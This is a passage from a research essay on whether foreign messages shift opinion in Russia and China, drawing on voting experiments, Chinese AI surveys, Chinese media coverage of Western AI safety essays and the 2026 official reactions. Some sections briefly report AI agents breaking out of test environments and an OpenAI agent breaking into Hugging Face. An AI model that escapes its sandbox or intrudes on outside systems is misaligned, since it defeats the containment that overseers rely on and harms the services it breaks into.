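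Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Wedging and Chilling*, used a natural experiment from an episode of online activism in China to study how official rebuttals affect behaviour. The rebuttals reduced information sharing, particularly among dissenters, without changing people's factual beliefs. Zhang and Gao think the rebuttals divided the activists and made their opinion look like a minority view. People can therefore stop acting on a belief they still hold, and a survey of beliefs would not show that they had stopped.

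### An opposition video before an election

The best evidence that information can change a political choice in Russia comes from the March 2018 presidential election. A year earlier, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had released a 49-minute film about Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev's hidden wealth. It had tens of millions of views, but few people in provincial cities had seen it.

*Can Authoritarian Propaganda Compete with the Opposition on Social Media?* (Rochlitz, Schoors and Zakharov, 2023) reports a telephone survey of 1,533 people in six such cities, conducted a few days before the vote. Interviewers asked people how they planned to vote, then asked a randomly chosen third whether they had seen Navalny's film, mentioned its subject and popularity, and texted them a link. Another third heard about a flattering new documentary on Putin, and the rest heard about neither. A week after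 the election, interviewers reached 862 of the same people and asked how they had voted.

Reported voting for Putin was 9 percentage points lower among people who had heard about Navalny's film than in the control group. The documentary about Putin made no difference overall, though it increased reported voting for him among people who got no news online. Neither film had a clear effect on turnout.

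Navalny's film worked on people who had been satisfied with the government but not on those already unhappy with it. The news-analysis experiment had the opposite result. Perhaps the film told satisfied viewers something new, while unhappy viewers had already made up their minds. The subject probably mattered too, since a loyal Russian can resent a minister for stealing public money without siding with a foreign country. By 2023 the main complaint against the government was the war, and accepting that complaint could feel like siding with the enemy.

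An effect of 9 points is surprisingly large for a phone call and a link that many people must have ignored. With under 300 people in each group, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 8 points, although adjusting for how people had planned to vote makes the estimate more precise. The votes are also self-reported, and hearing an interviewer mention Navalny without disapproval might have made some people more willing to admit that they had not voted for Putin, without changing how they voted.

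In earlier experiments, reported in *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy*, Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues (2022) also found effects on voting, but in both directions. Before the 2016 parliamentary election, they gave randomly chosen Russians a month's free access to TV Rain, the country's only independent television channel, which by then operated online behind a paywall. In a survey of 1,211 people, those who relied on newspapers and ordinary television became less likely to vote for the ruling party, United Russia. Among those who relied on social media, people who had planned to support the party became more likely to turn out and vote for it, while those who had not planned to became less likely to do so, and the two effects cancelled out.

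Both sources were Russian. Navalny was a politician telling Russians what had happened to their own money, and TV Rain's journalists lived in the country they reported on. Foreigners would struggle to match either, and Medvedev could easily have dismissed a film about his yachts if an American agency had made it. The experiments are good evidence that some loyal citizens will change their vote when they learn something damaging, but they provide little evidence about whether those citizens would listen to an outsider. Russia has since suppressed domestic sources too, imprisoning Navalny in 2021 and shutting down TV Rain and nearly all other independent media in March 2022.

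### When people have heard it all before

A single message may also fail because it competes with thousands of earlier ones. *Framing Foreign Aid* (Shen and Huang, 2026) gives an example from China, where state media have praised the country's aid to poorer nations since the 1950s. In early 2026, Shen and Huang showed 2,959 Chinese internet users short texts adapted from the *People's Daily*. Some presented foreign aid as good for the economy, some as good for China's standing in the world, and some as a humanitarian duty.

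None of the texts significantly increased support for foreign aid, whether or not they named the newspaper. Average support was already about 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but most people could have given a higher rating, and they had no reason to hide a more favourable view of a government policy. Shen and Huang think that years of similar messages had already had most of their effect.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a person's opinion is the average of all the messages they have absorbed, each scored from 0 to 10. Someone who has absorbed 100 messages averaging 7.2 then reads one that scores 10:

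(100 × 7.2 + 10) ÷ 101 ≈ 7.23

The new message moves the first person's opinion by 0.03 points. It would move the opinion of someone who had absorbed only four messages by 0.56 points. A message from abroad that argues the other way and scores 0 would lower the first person's opinion by 0.07 points and the second person's by 1.44.

The data fit this explanation loosely. The texts, especially those about economic and political benefits, tended to have more effect on people who said they never saw news about foreign aid than on people who saw it daily. But very few people were in either group, and people who never see such news probably differ from daily readers in other ways. The experiment also divided its participants into 14 groups of about 210, so a comparison between two of them could miss a shift of 0.3 points. And the texts may just have been unconvincing. Shen and Huang cite a review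 of 48 experiments on propaganda in China, over half of which found no significant effect.

If long exposure does explain the result, short experiments underestimate what state media achieve over decades, and may also underestimate what a foreign broadcaster could achieve in that time if it had an audience and sustained funding.

### Which attitudes should move most easily

An attitude should be easiest to change when it is new, weakly held and not tied to loyalty. People who have heard little about a subject give more weight to the next thing they hear. Those with no firm opinion also have no counterarguments ready, which may be why a single open conversation with a chatbot changed Americans' views on basic income so much. And people lose less by changing their minds when they can do so without siding against their country or leaders. Support for the war in Ukraine has none of these traits,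 so it is a poor guide to how people would respond on a less charged subject.

The domestic government can take advantage of a new subject too, and it usually reaches people first. Early in the war in Ukraine, Chinese state media blamed the United States, which seems to have made Chinese people more sympathetic to Russia, especially the less nationalistic among them. A foreign group that waits until state media have settled on a position on AI may find that people's opinions are already difficult to change.

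Attitudes that change easily are also less likely to lead to action. Someone who has just become mildly worried about AI probably won't take risks over it, and may stop worrying within a week. Even anger at false state news apparently didn't lead to more protest in East Germany. A campaign meant to prompt action may do better with people who already agree, as the British petitions did.

Whether AI is such a subject depends on what people already associate with it. A shopkeeper in Chengdu who has never wondered whether machines could escape human control has no opinion to defend, and might find a foreign article on the danger interesting. If she has heard for years that AI will make China strong, she may read the same article as an attempt to keep China weak. She could also come to fear the technology and still want China to have the best AI.

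## What people in China think about AI and how foreign warnings were received

No published study appears to have tested a foreign campaign to change attitudes to AI in a closed society. Researchers have shown people in China foreign criticism of the country's record on women's rights and its response to COVID-19, but none seem to have compared the views of people there who read a foreign warning about AI with the views of those who did not. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from opinion surveys, a study of how Chinese media covered Western essays on AI, and the reactions of Chinese officials and state media to warnings from American AI researchers in September 2026.

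A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign Chinese internet users to read a translated foreign essay on the risk of losing control of AI, the same essay under a Chinese scientist's name, or an article on an unrelated topic, then ask for their views a month later. Comparing the first two groups would show whether readers discount foreign warnings. In a 2024 survey of Beijing students, about 17 percent thought AI could threaten the human race. An experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 4,500 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 17 to 21 percent. Shen and Huang surveyed almost 3,000 Chinese internet users about foreign aid in early 2026, so sample size is probably not the main obstacle.

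### What surveys find

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, found that 69 percent of people in China think the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. The gap existed before ChatGPT was released. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, cite an Ipsos poll from January 2022 in which 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks. The pollsters used different questions and samples, so the two Chinese figures do not show that optimism fell by 9 points. International online polls also tend to miss older, poorer and rural people in China, who may see fewer benefits.

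The Chinese government publicizes this optimism. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a short English-language item from the state news agency, gives the 69 percent figure without naming the survey. It suggests that the reasons may be practical benefits in daily life, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change.

We can learn little about people's views on losing control of AI from general questions about its benefits and risks. Someone who expects cheaper medicine and better translation can also think that very advanced AI might be impossible to stop. The survey by Corvino and Li is more useful because it covered specific dangers and policies. In April 2024 they surveyed 1,028 students at China's two most prestigious universities, Peking and Tsinghua. The table compares the students' answers with those of American adults in polls from 2022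 and 2023, though the questions match only roughly.

| Subject | Students in Beijing | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for, 6% against | 55–82% for |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% see one, 64% do not | 44% in one poll thought extinction at least somewhat likely |
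| AI becoming more intelligent than humans | 50% expect it, 33% do not | 67% think it at least moderately likely |

Elite students differ from the general public in any country, so part of the gap may come from comparing students with adults of all ages.

Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and even more wanted the government to regulate it. They may have trusted regulation to deal with the harms. Most of them would therefore already agree with a foreign message that AI needs strict rules, but more would resist a message that companies should stop training larger models.

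The 8-point lead for opponents of a pause has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In an earlier Chinese poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing organisation run by the scientist Zeng Yi, 27 percent of respondents supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6 percent supported a pause on all research on large models. If respondents could choose only one of those answers, about a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35 percent. Yet 91 percent thought that ethics, safety and governance rules should be mandatory for every large model used in social services.

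Support for working with the United States is harder to interpret. Corvino and Li asked students whether they agreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61 percent disagreed and 26 percent agreed. Most of those who disagreed probably thought safety required cooperation. But students who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed, so the share who believed cooperation would help may be lower than 61 percent.

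Students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans in a similar poll also put AI last, so the low ranking is not unique to China. But when the students ranked the dangers of AI itself, existential risk received the second most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Most likely, a minority took the risk very seriously while most gave it little thought.

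In principle, a campaign about extinction could change many more minds than one about regulation, because 83 percent of the students did not already see a threat. But 64 percent of all the students disagreed that there was one, and a first article should move them less easily than people with no opinion.

### Who answered, and how freely

Corvino and Li recruited through Treehole, online forums open only to current students of each university, and paid participants 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). They checked internet addresses and allowed one response per account, which kept out bots and most outsiders. These checks could not make the volunteers typical of other students, since people who choose to answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their classmates. The volunteers certainly do not represent people outside universities, such as pensioners in Gansu.

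The students also had to give their WeChat IDs to collect the money. The researchers kept answers anonymous, but a nervous student had no way to check this, and people are most likely to misstate their views on questions where the government's position is obvious. Corvino and Li point out that only the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States had political implications, and that the answers to both matched official preferences.

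Two details suggest that fear did not shape most of the answers. Americans, under no such pressure, supported regulation at similar rates in some polls. The students also chose surveillance as their greatest worry about AI, even though their government has built one of the world's largest surveillance systems. Misinformation would have been a safer answer for a student trying to please the authorities.

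The survey's age is a bigger problem. Respondents answered before the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025 and before AI agents began breaking out of their test environments. No published survey appears to have repeated these questions in China since autumn 2026, so we don't know whether the warnings that year changed public opinion. No survey in Russia, Iran or Vietnam seems to have covered loss-of-control risk in comparable detail. The Chinese figures are a poor guide to opinion in those countries, because each has a different AI industry and relationship with the United States.

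### Western essays in Chinese media

Foreign ideas about AI already reach Chinese readers without a campaign. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports a study of 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, collected the sources by hand. All four essays predict AI far more capable than humans within a few years, and none was written for a Chinese audience.

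| Essay | Chinese sources found | Likely total readership |
|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |

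Chinese coverage of the essays was quick and mostly respectful. The day after Amodei's essay came out in January 2026, AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, published an earnest summary that called Amodei, a prominent supporter of American restrictions on chip exports to China, "gentle and elegant". Major technology and finance outlets covered all four essays, and The Paper, a state media outlet, picked up two of them. Anyone in mainland China could apparently open the originals without a VPN. Chinese media also covered a panel on existential risk that US Senator Bernie Sanders held in April with two Chinese academics, and one widely republished commentary stressed his proposal for an international treaty.

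A readership of a million is large for a foreign essay and tiny for China, at about 1 in 1,400 people. It is still far more than most direct campaigns could hope for. Suppose half of the million read enough to follow the argument, a tenth of those changed their minds, and 40 percent of the converts still held the new view a month later:

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 20,000 people

Those are the rates assumed earlier for viewers of an emailed video. Under that example's most generous assumptions, a campaign would have to send about 60 million emails to achieve the same result. The Chinese outlets did the work for free because the essays interested their readers.

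#### The missing passages

Only 43 percent of the sources covering the four essays mentioned rivalry between China and the United States, although it is a central theme of all four. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent, or about four sources, for Amodei's essay.

Some of the changes were small. A Chinese recruitment firm translated "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) as "large state entities". AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" without the events involving China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site with an American-sounding name, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. It kept the general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI.

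AI Frontiers attributes most of these cuts to editors' own choices rather than state instructions, because the originals were available and a few sources discussed China openly. Some editors were presumably being careful, while others may have thought their readers cared more about the technology than about geopolitics.

The cuts probably made the warnings more persuasive, because they removed the kind of criticism that caused a backlash in Gruffydd-Jones's experiments. Readers got the rest in fluent Chinese from an outlet they had chosen, but without information that would have helped them judge the source. Someone who later discovers that Amodei called their government a threat may wonder what else the translator left out and trust the warning less.

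#### Why coverage is not attitude change

AI Frontiers describes the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic engagement, but in its main figure, 85 percent of the 61 sources were neutral. These sources took no position on the claims in "AI 2027." Readers of a neutral summary learn that some Americans expect a disaster, but they can still dismiss the prediction as far-fetched.

The study also counted articles and page views, not opinions. One person can view a page several times or close it after reading the headline. Selective exposure is likely, since readers of a specialist AI account already followed the subject. Growing worry could just as easily have caused the growth in coverage as resulted from it.

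The study shows that foreign arguments about losing control of AI can reach Chinese readers more easily than foreign arguments on most political subjects. Editors in China were willing to publish them, so a foreign group may achieve more by writing something these editors want to translate than by trying to get around them.

### The American alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development of advanced AI, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival companies, agreed. *业界大佬齐发声后，研究人员再发警告：AI可能消灭全人类* (华侨网, 2026), a report on an overseas Chinese news site, adds that President Trump dismissed the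 companies' calls for regulation as a hoax and told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there.

The *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by the *People's Daily*, reported on 10 September that three Anthropic researchers had warned of AI destroying humanity within the decade. Its headline called this a "doomsday warning". Cowhig (2026) translated the opening of the report, which relays the researchers' fears without rebutting them. People in China could therefore read the warning in a state newspaper, without a VPN or a foreign broadcaster. Perhaps the editors found it easy to publish because the researchers were criticising American companies. State media have often chosen to report the foreign criticism most likely to annoy Chinese readers, but this criticism gave them no reason to be annoyed.

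The calls to slow down were more awkward, because some of the people making them also talked about beating China. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the calls at a press conference on 14 September. English-language coverage, including The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), described his answer as a rebuff to "fearmongering", which makes it sound as if the ministry had dismissed the danger of AI itself.

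Guo's Chinese words are closer to "spreading threat narratives of all kinds". Guo said that such narratives, together with confrontation and malicious competition, would only disrupt the global governance of AI and served nobody's interests. According to *中國外交部：散播各種威脅敘事只會干擾人工智能全球治理進程* (俄羅斯衛星通訊社, 2026), a report by the Russian news agency Sputnik, Guo was answering a journalist who said that Musk and others wanted AI companies to slow down and thought China's strength in AI could endanger American national security. *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (法治网, 2026), on the website of China's *Legal Daily*, mentions only the claim that Chinese AI threatens the United States.

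So the "threat narratives" may have been mainly about a threat from China. Guo did not say whether AI could escape human control, and neither accepted nor explicitly rejected a slowdown. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) and other foreign reports described the answer as a rejection, which is reasonable given its tone. But the answer is weak evidence that Chinese officials think the risk is imaginary. Judging how a closed society received a foreign message means checking what officials were asked as well as how newspapers translated the reply.

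### What Chinese officials fear

The day before Guo spoke, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Chen listed six main risks. The first was to social stability, from deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare". Cyberattacks and the theft of personal information came next. Chen did not mention human extinction. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) adds that Chen thought hostile use of AI could endanger the country's political system and ideology.

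A foreign group that used chatbots to warn millions of Chinese people about AI would be doing something very like what Chen fears most, so the ministry might treat the warning as an attack even if officials privately agreed with it.

Many Chinese policymakers also believe that they could deal with a dangerous system. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they usually see AI as powerful but governable. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report carried by The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by unplugging it, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible.

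That confidence may be the real point of disagreement with the American researchers. A government that can cut off a province's internet has a better chance than most of stopping a system inside its borders, but it has no such power over a system running on servers in Texas, or one that has copied itself to several countries. A foreign article explaining this would probably do more to persuade a sceptical official than another estimate of the chance of extinction, because it would address the official's reason for not worrying.

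### From "cognitive fog" to human survival

Party journals took several different lines on AI during 2026. In June, the Party theory journal *Hongqi Wengao* published Yang Jianlei's essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (杨, 2026), which described panic about machines replacing humans as a kind of fog. The essay blamed this panic on ignorance of how the technology works and warned that panic could lead to strategic mistakes. It described AI as a tool without consciousness or judgement of its own. Yang may have been thinking more about jobs and human dignity than about extinction.

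In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A few days later the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (“Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?”; 钟言, 2026). Zhong Yan opens by saying that something humanity had long feared had finally happened.

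Zhong relies heavily on foreign thinkers. The article explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. It cites Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI gets completely out of control. It also gives the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, but concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real. Zhong faults the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and presents the break-in as proof.

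*Qiushi* itself, the Party's most authoritative journal, went further on 16 November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), signed Qing Yuan, warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing writes that during an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and there could even be major safety risks "that threaten human survival". This is essentially the same argument the American researchers make, but Qing does not attribute it to anyone foreign.

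It takes up one sentence of a long article that is mostly about other subjects, such as deepfakes, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing recommends better monitoring, emergency plans and red lines, but does not propose slowing down. Qing also says countries should first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and accuses "certain countries" of exaggerating security concerns, repeatedly imposing export controls and setting up exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. This is the familiar Chinese charge that the United States uses security as an excuse to hold other countries back.

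求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract posted on the journal's website eleven days later, repeats the sentence on human survival, so the sentence was not a slip. But it has not become standard wording. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (张, 2026), published in the *People's Daily* on 1 December, Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, lists loss of control among the risks of AI but does not mention human survival.

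### Two ways to read the Chinese reaction

Some observers would see this as a success for foreign persuasion. Chinese readers had encountered Western essays on the subject for years, and Zhong names the foreign thinkers behind the argument. By November a Party journal was warning about misaligned goals and an intelligence explosion, ideas that Western writers had developed over decades. Chinese scientists helped spread these ideas. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), a February interview in China Daily, Zeng Yi discussed an international open letter calling for a temporary ban on superintelligence and argued that safety should come first. In July Zeng told a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed.

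Others would say that China reached its position on its own. bangkokbiznews' *จีนมองไปถึงวันที่เอไอหลุดการควบคุม เริ่มวางกฎตั้งแต่ปี 2567* (2026) traces official planning for AI that escapes control back to 2024, with more detailed guidance in 2025 and rules for AI agents in 2026. In July 2026, two months before the American alarm, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. Qing and Zhang both quote that speech and present it as the basis for policy. They also propose remedies one would expect from the Chinese government, namely state supervision, technical standards and a larger role for the United Nations.

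The dates are strong evidence against one version of the first reading, in which the September warnings produced the November article. Almost everything in Qing's sentence had appeared on *Qiushi*'s website in July, including Musk's view that AI might threaten human existence. But in November a Party writer stated the danger directly instead of attributing it to foreigners. The September warnings may have made that easier, as may the summer's security incidents, which also worried American researchers. When people in two countries react to the same event, their views can change in the same way without either group persuading the other.

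But the dates do not rule out slower foreign influence. The 2024 guidance came a year after China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, and after Hinton and others had made the risk of extinction from AI worldwide news. The Chinese officials who wrote rules about loss of control in 2024 could have taken some of their ideas from abroad, even if the rules themselves originated in China.

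Most likely, foreign writers and scientists supplied much of the argument that AI could escape control, Chinese experts and editors adapted it, and the Party decided for itself what to do. The American call to slow down, which came suddenly and was mixed with talk of beating China, seems to have persuaded hardly anyone in authority. Tsinghua CISS (2025), a security research centre in Beijing, published a scholar's account of a similar split, in which scientists and policymakers from many countries nodded gravely when Hinton spoke in Shanghai in July 2025, but their countries then went back to competing.

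All of this evidence concerns officials, editors and experts, and the effect of foreign warnings on ordinary people is unknown. They have at least heard the warning from a source their government cannot easily disown. In Turkey, foreign criticism changed people's views only when politicians they supported endorsed it. A foreign group that wants people in China to take loss of control seriously can now quote *Qiushi*, though nothing there supports slowing AI development.

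## What happened when foreign information concerned pollution, climate or modified food

Before AI, people in China had heard about other technical risks partly from abroad. People can worry about dirty air or unfamiliar crops without feeling disloyal, so foreign information about such risks might meet less resistance than foreign criticism of their government.

### The embassy's air readings

In April 2008, shortly before the Olympics, the US embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof and began posting hourly readings on Twitter for Americans in the city. The monitor measured PM2.5, particles fine enough to get deep into the lungs. China's official index didn't include PM2.5 and relied on data from local governments, which often manipulated the figures.

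On 19 November 2010 the embassy's account posted a reading above 500 and called the air "crazily bad". The official Chinese assessment that day was "mildly polluted". Pollution Solutions, a trade website, says the government at first called the American monitors "illegal". It says Chinese citizens read the tweets through gaps in the firewall, grew indignant and forced the government to change.

Ordinary residents do not seem to have reacted that way. *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2019) checked whether people in Beijing behaved as though they knew the embassy's figures. In 2011 and 2012, residents searched the web for "smog" no more often in weeks with bad readings than in cleaner weeks, and they made about as many card purchases in shops. China blocked Twitter, so most people probably never saw the readings. From 2013, when the Chinese government published its own PM2.5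 data, residents searched more and shopped less in weeks when the embassy's readings were bad.

People could see the haze before 2013, but many thought it was fog. On 27 November 2011, newspapers and the national weather service blamed dense fog for flight delays across northern China. Satellites showed that particle pollution in many northern cities was about nine times the usual level in China. Chinese journalists often made the same mistake. Chai Jing, who made a famous documentary about air pollution in 2015, recalled that in 2004 she believed the haze was fog, even though she had reported on pollution around the country.

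### From tweets to a national network

The embassy probably had its effect through a much smaller audience of environmental activists, who followed its readings and used the gap between American and official figures to demand better data. Barwick and colleagues think the resulting outcry on social media helped persuade the environment ministry to publish figures that people would trust.

The dates fit this explanation. In November 2010 a draft of new air quality standards said that China was not ready for a national PM2.5 limit, but a second draft a year later included one. The argument over the "crazily bad" reading and a campaign called "Measuring Air Quality for our Motherland" on Weibo, a Chinese social network, both happened between the two drafts. Environmental groups in China often present themselves as partners of the government, and this campaign appealed to officials to protect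 people's health.

But Chinese scientists had been pressing for PM2.5 rules since the early 2000s, and a growing middle class wanted cleaner air. Nobody can calculate how much the embassy contributed from one policy change in one country. The American readings gave activists stronger proof, but might have remained a service for foreigners if the activists hadn't been there.

The national monitoring network started in three waves between the beginning of 2013 and the end of 2014, and eventually had more than 1,400 stations in 337 cities. An index of web searches for "smog" jumped from 175 in December 2012 to 4,400 in January 2013. Severe smog covered much of northern China for about two weeks that January, so monitoring alone did not cause the jump. *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities* notes that Chinese and foreign media reported widely on the smog.

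Barwick and colleagues compared cities before and after each began monitoring its air pollution. Within a year, searches for smog had risen by 0.75 standard deviations and sales of air purifiers had roughly doubled. People also began to shop less in polluted weeks, but those in neighbouring cities without monitors did not. People seem to have needed figures for their own city's air before they changed their behaviour.

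Attitudes changed too. In a national survey of 83,237 respondents between 2012 and 2018, concern about the environment rose after monitoring began, while concern about corruption, jobs, housing and other subjects did not. Before monitoring, people in polluted cities were no more worried about the environment than people in clean ones, but afterwards they were considerably more worried. This is a clearer change in attitude than fact checks about the war in Ukraine produced in Russia, but the information came from the Chinese government and concerned people's own health.

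#### Whether the air got cleaner

In *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, Jha and La Nauze (2022) used satellite data from many countries to measure air pollution. Their sample had 466 cities, of which 50 had American monitors, according to CREA's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*. After an embassy began tweeting its readings, PM2.5 in the city fell by an average of 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. The University of Queensland (2022) estimates the health benefits in the median city at 171 million Australian dollars a year.

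The reason pollution fell is less certain. In an article by Schoenberger, the economist Marshall Burke presumes that greater public awareness led local officials to act. That is more likely where people can use Twitter freely, so the average drop of 2 to 4 micrograms may not apply to Beijing. Even if it did, it would have been only about 3 to 5 percent of Beijing's average level in 2015. Under a government plan, PM2.5 fell by over 30 percent on average in more than 70 major Chinese cities between 2013 and 2017. If the embassy helped bring about that plan, its indirect effect was much larger than anything it achieved by informing residents.

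A domestic monitoring network also protects people from losing air data if a foreign source stops publishing it. *Air quality indicators* (Achanta and Aung, 2025) reports that the United States suspended public access to its embassies' air data in March 2025. By then China had its own monitors, but some other countries lost their only reliable source.

### China's turn on climate

Foreign governments not only informed China about climate change but also pressed it for years to limit emissions, which it resisted. China had helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but in negotiations it argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should pay more to fix it. Some Chinese commentators described a "low-carbon conspiracy", in which the West was using climate change to hold back China's development.

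In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that China acted once its leaders saw climate change as a threat to China rather than mostly someone else's problem. Chan dates the turning point to the late 2000s in one passage and to the mid-2000s in another. The earlier date refers to a four-year study by twelve Chinese government agencies. Published in 2006, it found that climate change already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. Both dates could be right if experts were convinced first and leaders later. In 2007, President Hu Jintao still said that economic development came first for developing countries and that rich countries should lead in cutting emissions.

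Energy security is the main rival explanation, since China imports more oil and gas than any other country. Chan replies that a government worried only about imports would have kept burning coal, which China has plenty of. But air pollution gave the government another reason to burn less coal. From 2013 it replaced coal with natural gas for some winter heating in the north, as part of its plan to reduce smog. The move away from coal is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese leaders were worried about the climate.

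Industrial ambition could explain much of the rest. During the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025, the only electric cars Li saw on the streets came from two Chinese manufacturers (*Made in China*, 2026). Li thinks the cars showed China's influence on the climate better than any declaration. According to Ding and Seligsohn's *An Accidental Climate Revolution* (2026), Chinese delegates at the conference resisted stronger language in the final agreement. A government can build a huge clean energy industry because it believes climate scientists or because it wants to sell cars, and it probably does so for both reasons.

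None of this evidence measures Chinese public opinion, but Ding and Seligsohn describe how one Chinese audience reacted to a foreign warning. In June 2010 the former US vice president Al Gore spent nearly eight hours in a Beijing ballroom showing slides of collapsing glaciers and dying polar bears to 300 officials, executives, campaigners and volunteers. After each part, almost everyone asked what the solution was, and Gore offered little beyond vague mentions of wind and solar power. These people had chosen to attend a climate event, so they were not typical. They already accepted the danger, and further warnings were of little use to them.

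The conspiracy talk stopped after 2011, when clean technology became a core part of China's five-year plan. Chan leaves open whether censors removed it. If they did, some people may still have believed that climate policy was a Western trick but stopped saying so.

Chan concludes from this history that Chinese policymakers need their own reasons to take AI's large-scale risks seriously, and that they can do so without believing that superintelligence is near. Some of the domestic work has begun. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter, describes a 58-page report on AI safety from a think tank under the industry ministry. In 2026 the state planning agency called for faster work on a framework to prevent AI safety risks, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. However,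 the 2006 climate report could cite worsening droughts in China, while runaway AI has done no comparable damage there.

### Distrust of modified food

The Chinese government continued to support genetically modified food while the public turned against it. Chinese farmers have grown modified cotton since 1997, and the government issued safety certificates for modified rice and corn in 2009 (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2015, *Attitudes in China about Crops and Foods Developed by Biotechnology*).

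Cui and Shoemaker (2018), in *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food*, list 17 Chinese surveys on the subject, including their own. Supporters outnumbered opponents in eight of the nine surveys from 2002 to 2011, but in none of the eight from 2012 to 2016. The surveys asked different questions in different places, so the size of the shift is uncertain. In Cui and Shoemaker's 2016 survey of 2,063 people, about 12 percent supported GM food, 41 percent opposed it and 47 percent were neutral.

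Some Chinese opponents of modified food pointed to other countries' caution. The television host Cui Yongyuan made a widely circulated film about the controversy over it outside China, and about 41 percent of respondents in 2016 accepted the caution of Japan and some European countries as a reasonable argument against modified food. Other opponents treated the technology as a foreign attack. *How does Information Exposure Affect Public Attitudes Toward GMO in China?* records rumours that it was a biological weapon and that Chinese children were being used in experiments on modified rice. The second rumour had some basis, because American-led researchers had fed children in Hunan "golden rice", modified to provide vitamin A, without fully informing their parents. News of that trial caused a scandal in 2012.

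The reason opinion turned against modified food is harder to identify. *From Mind to Mouth* links Cui Yongyuan's film and his quarrel with the science writer Fang Zhouzi to a fall from 35 percent in 2002 to 13 percent in 2012 in the share of people who thought modified food was safe. But *Are Chinese Netizens Willing to Speak Out?* dates the quarrel to 2013, so it could not have caused that fall, though it may have made existing distrust worse. Scandals over contaminated food and recycled cooking oil probably also made people less willing to believe official assurances.

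Cui and Shoemaker asked respondents whether they agreed that modified crops might be American bioterrorism and that patriots should oppose them. About 14 percent agreed, 54 percent disagreed and 32 percent had no opinion. The question was a poor one because a person could accept either claim without the other. The respondents also all came from a finance course that one of the researchers taught, and nearly three-quarters had been to college. The 14 percent is good evidence that far more than a few cranks held the belief, but only a rough guide to how common it was in China.

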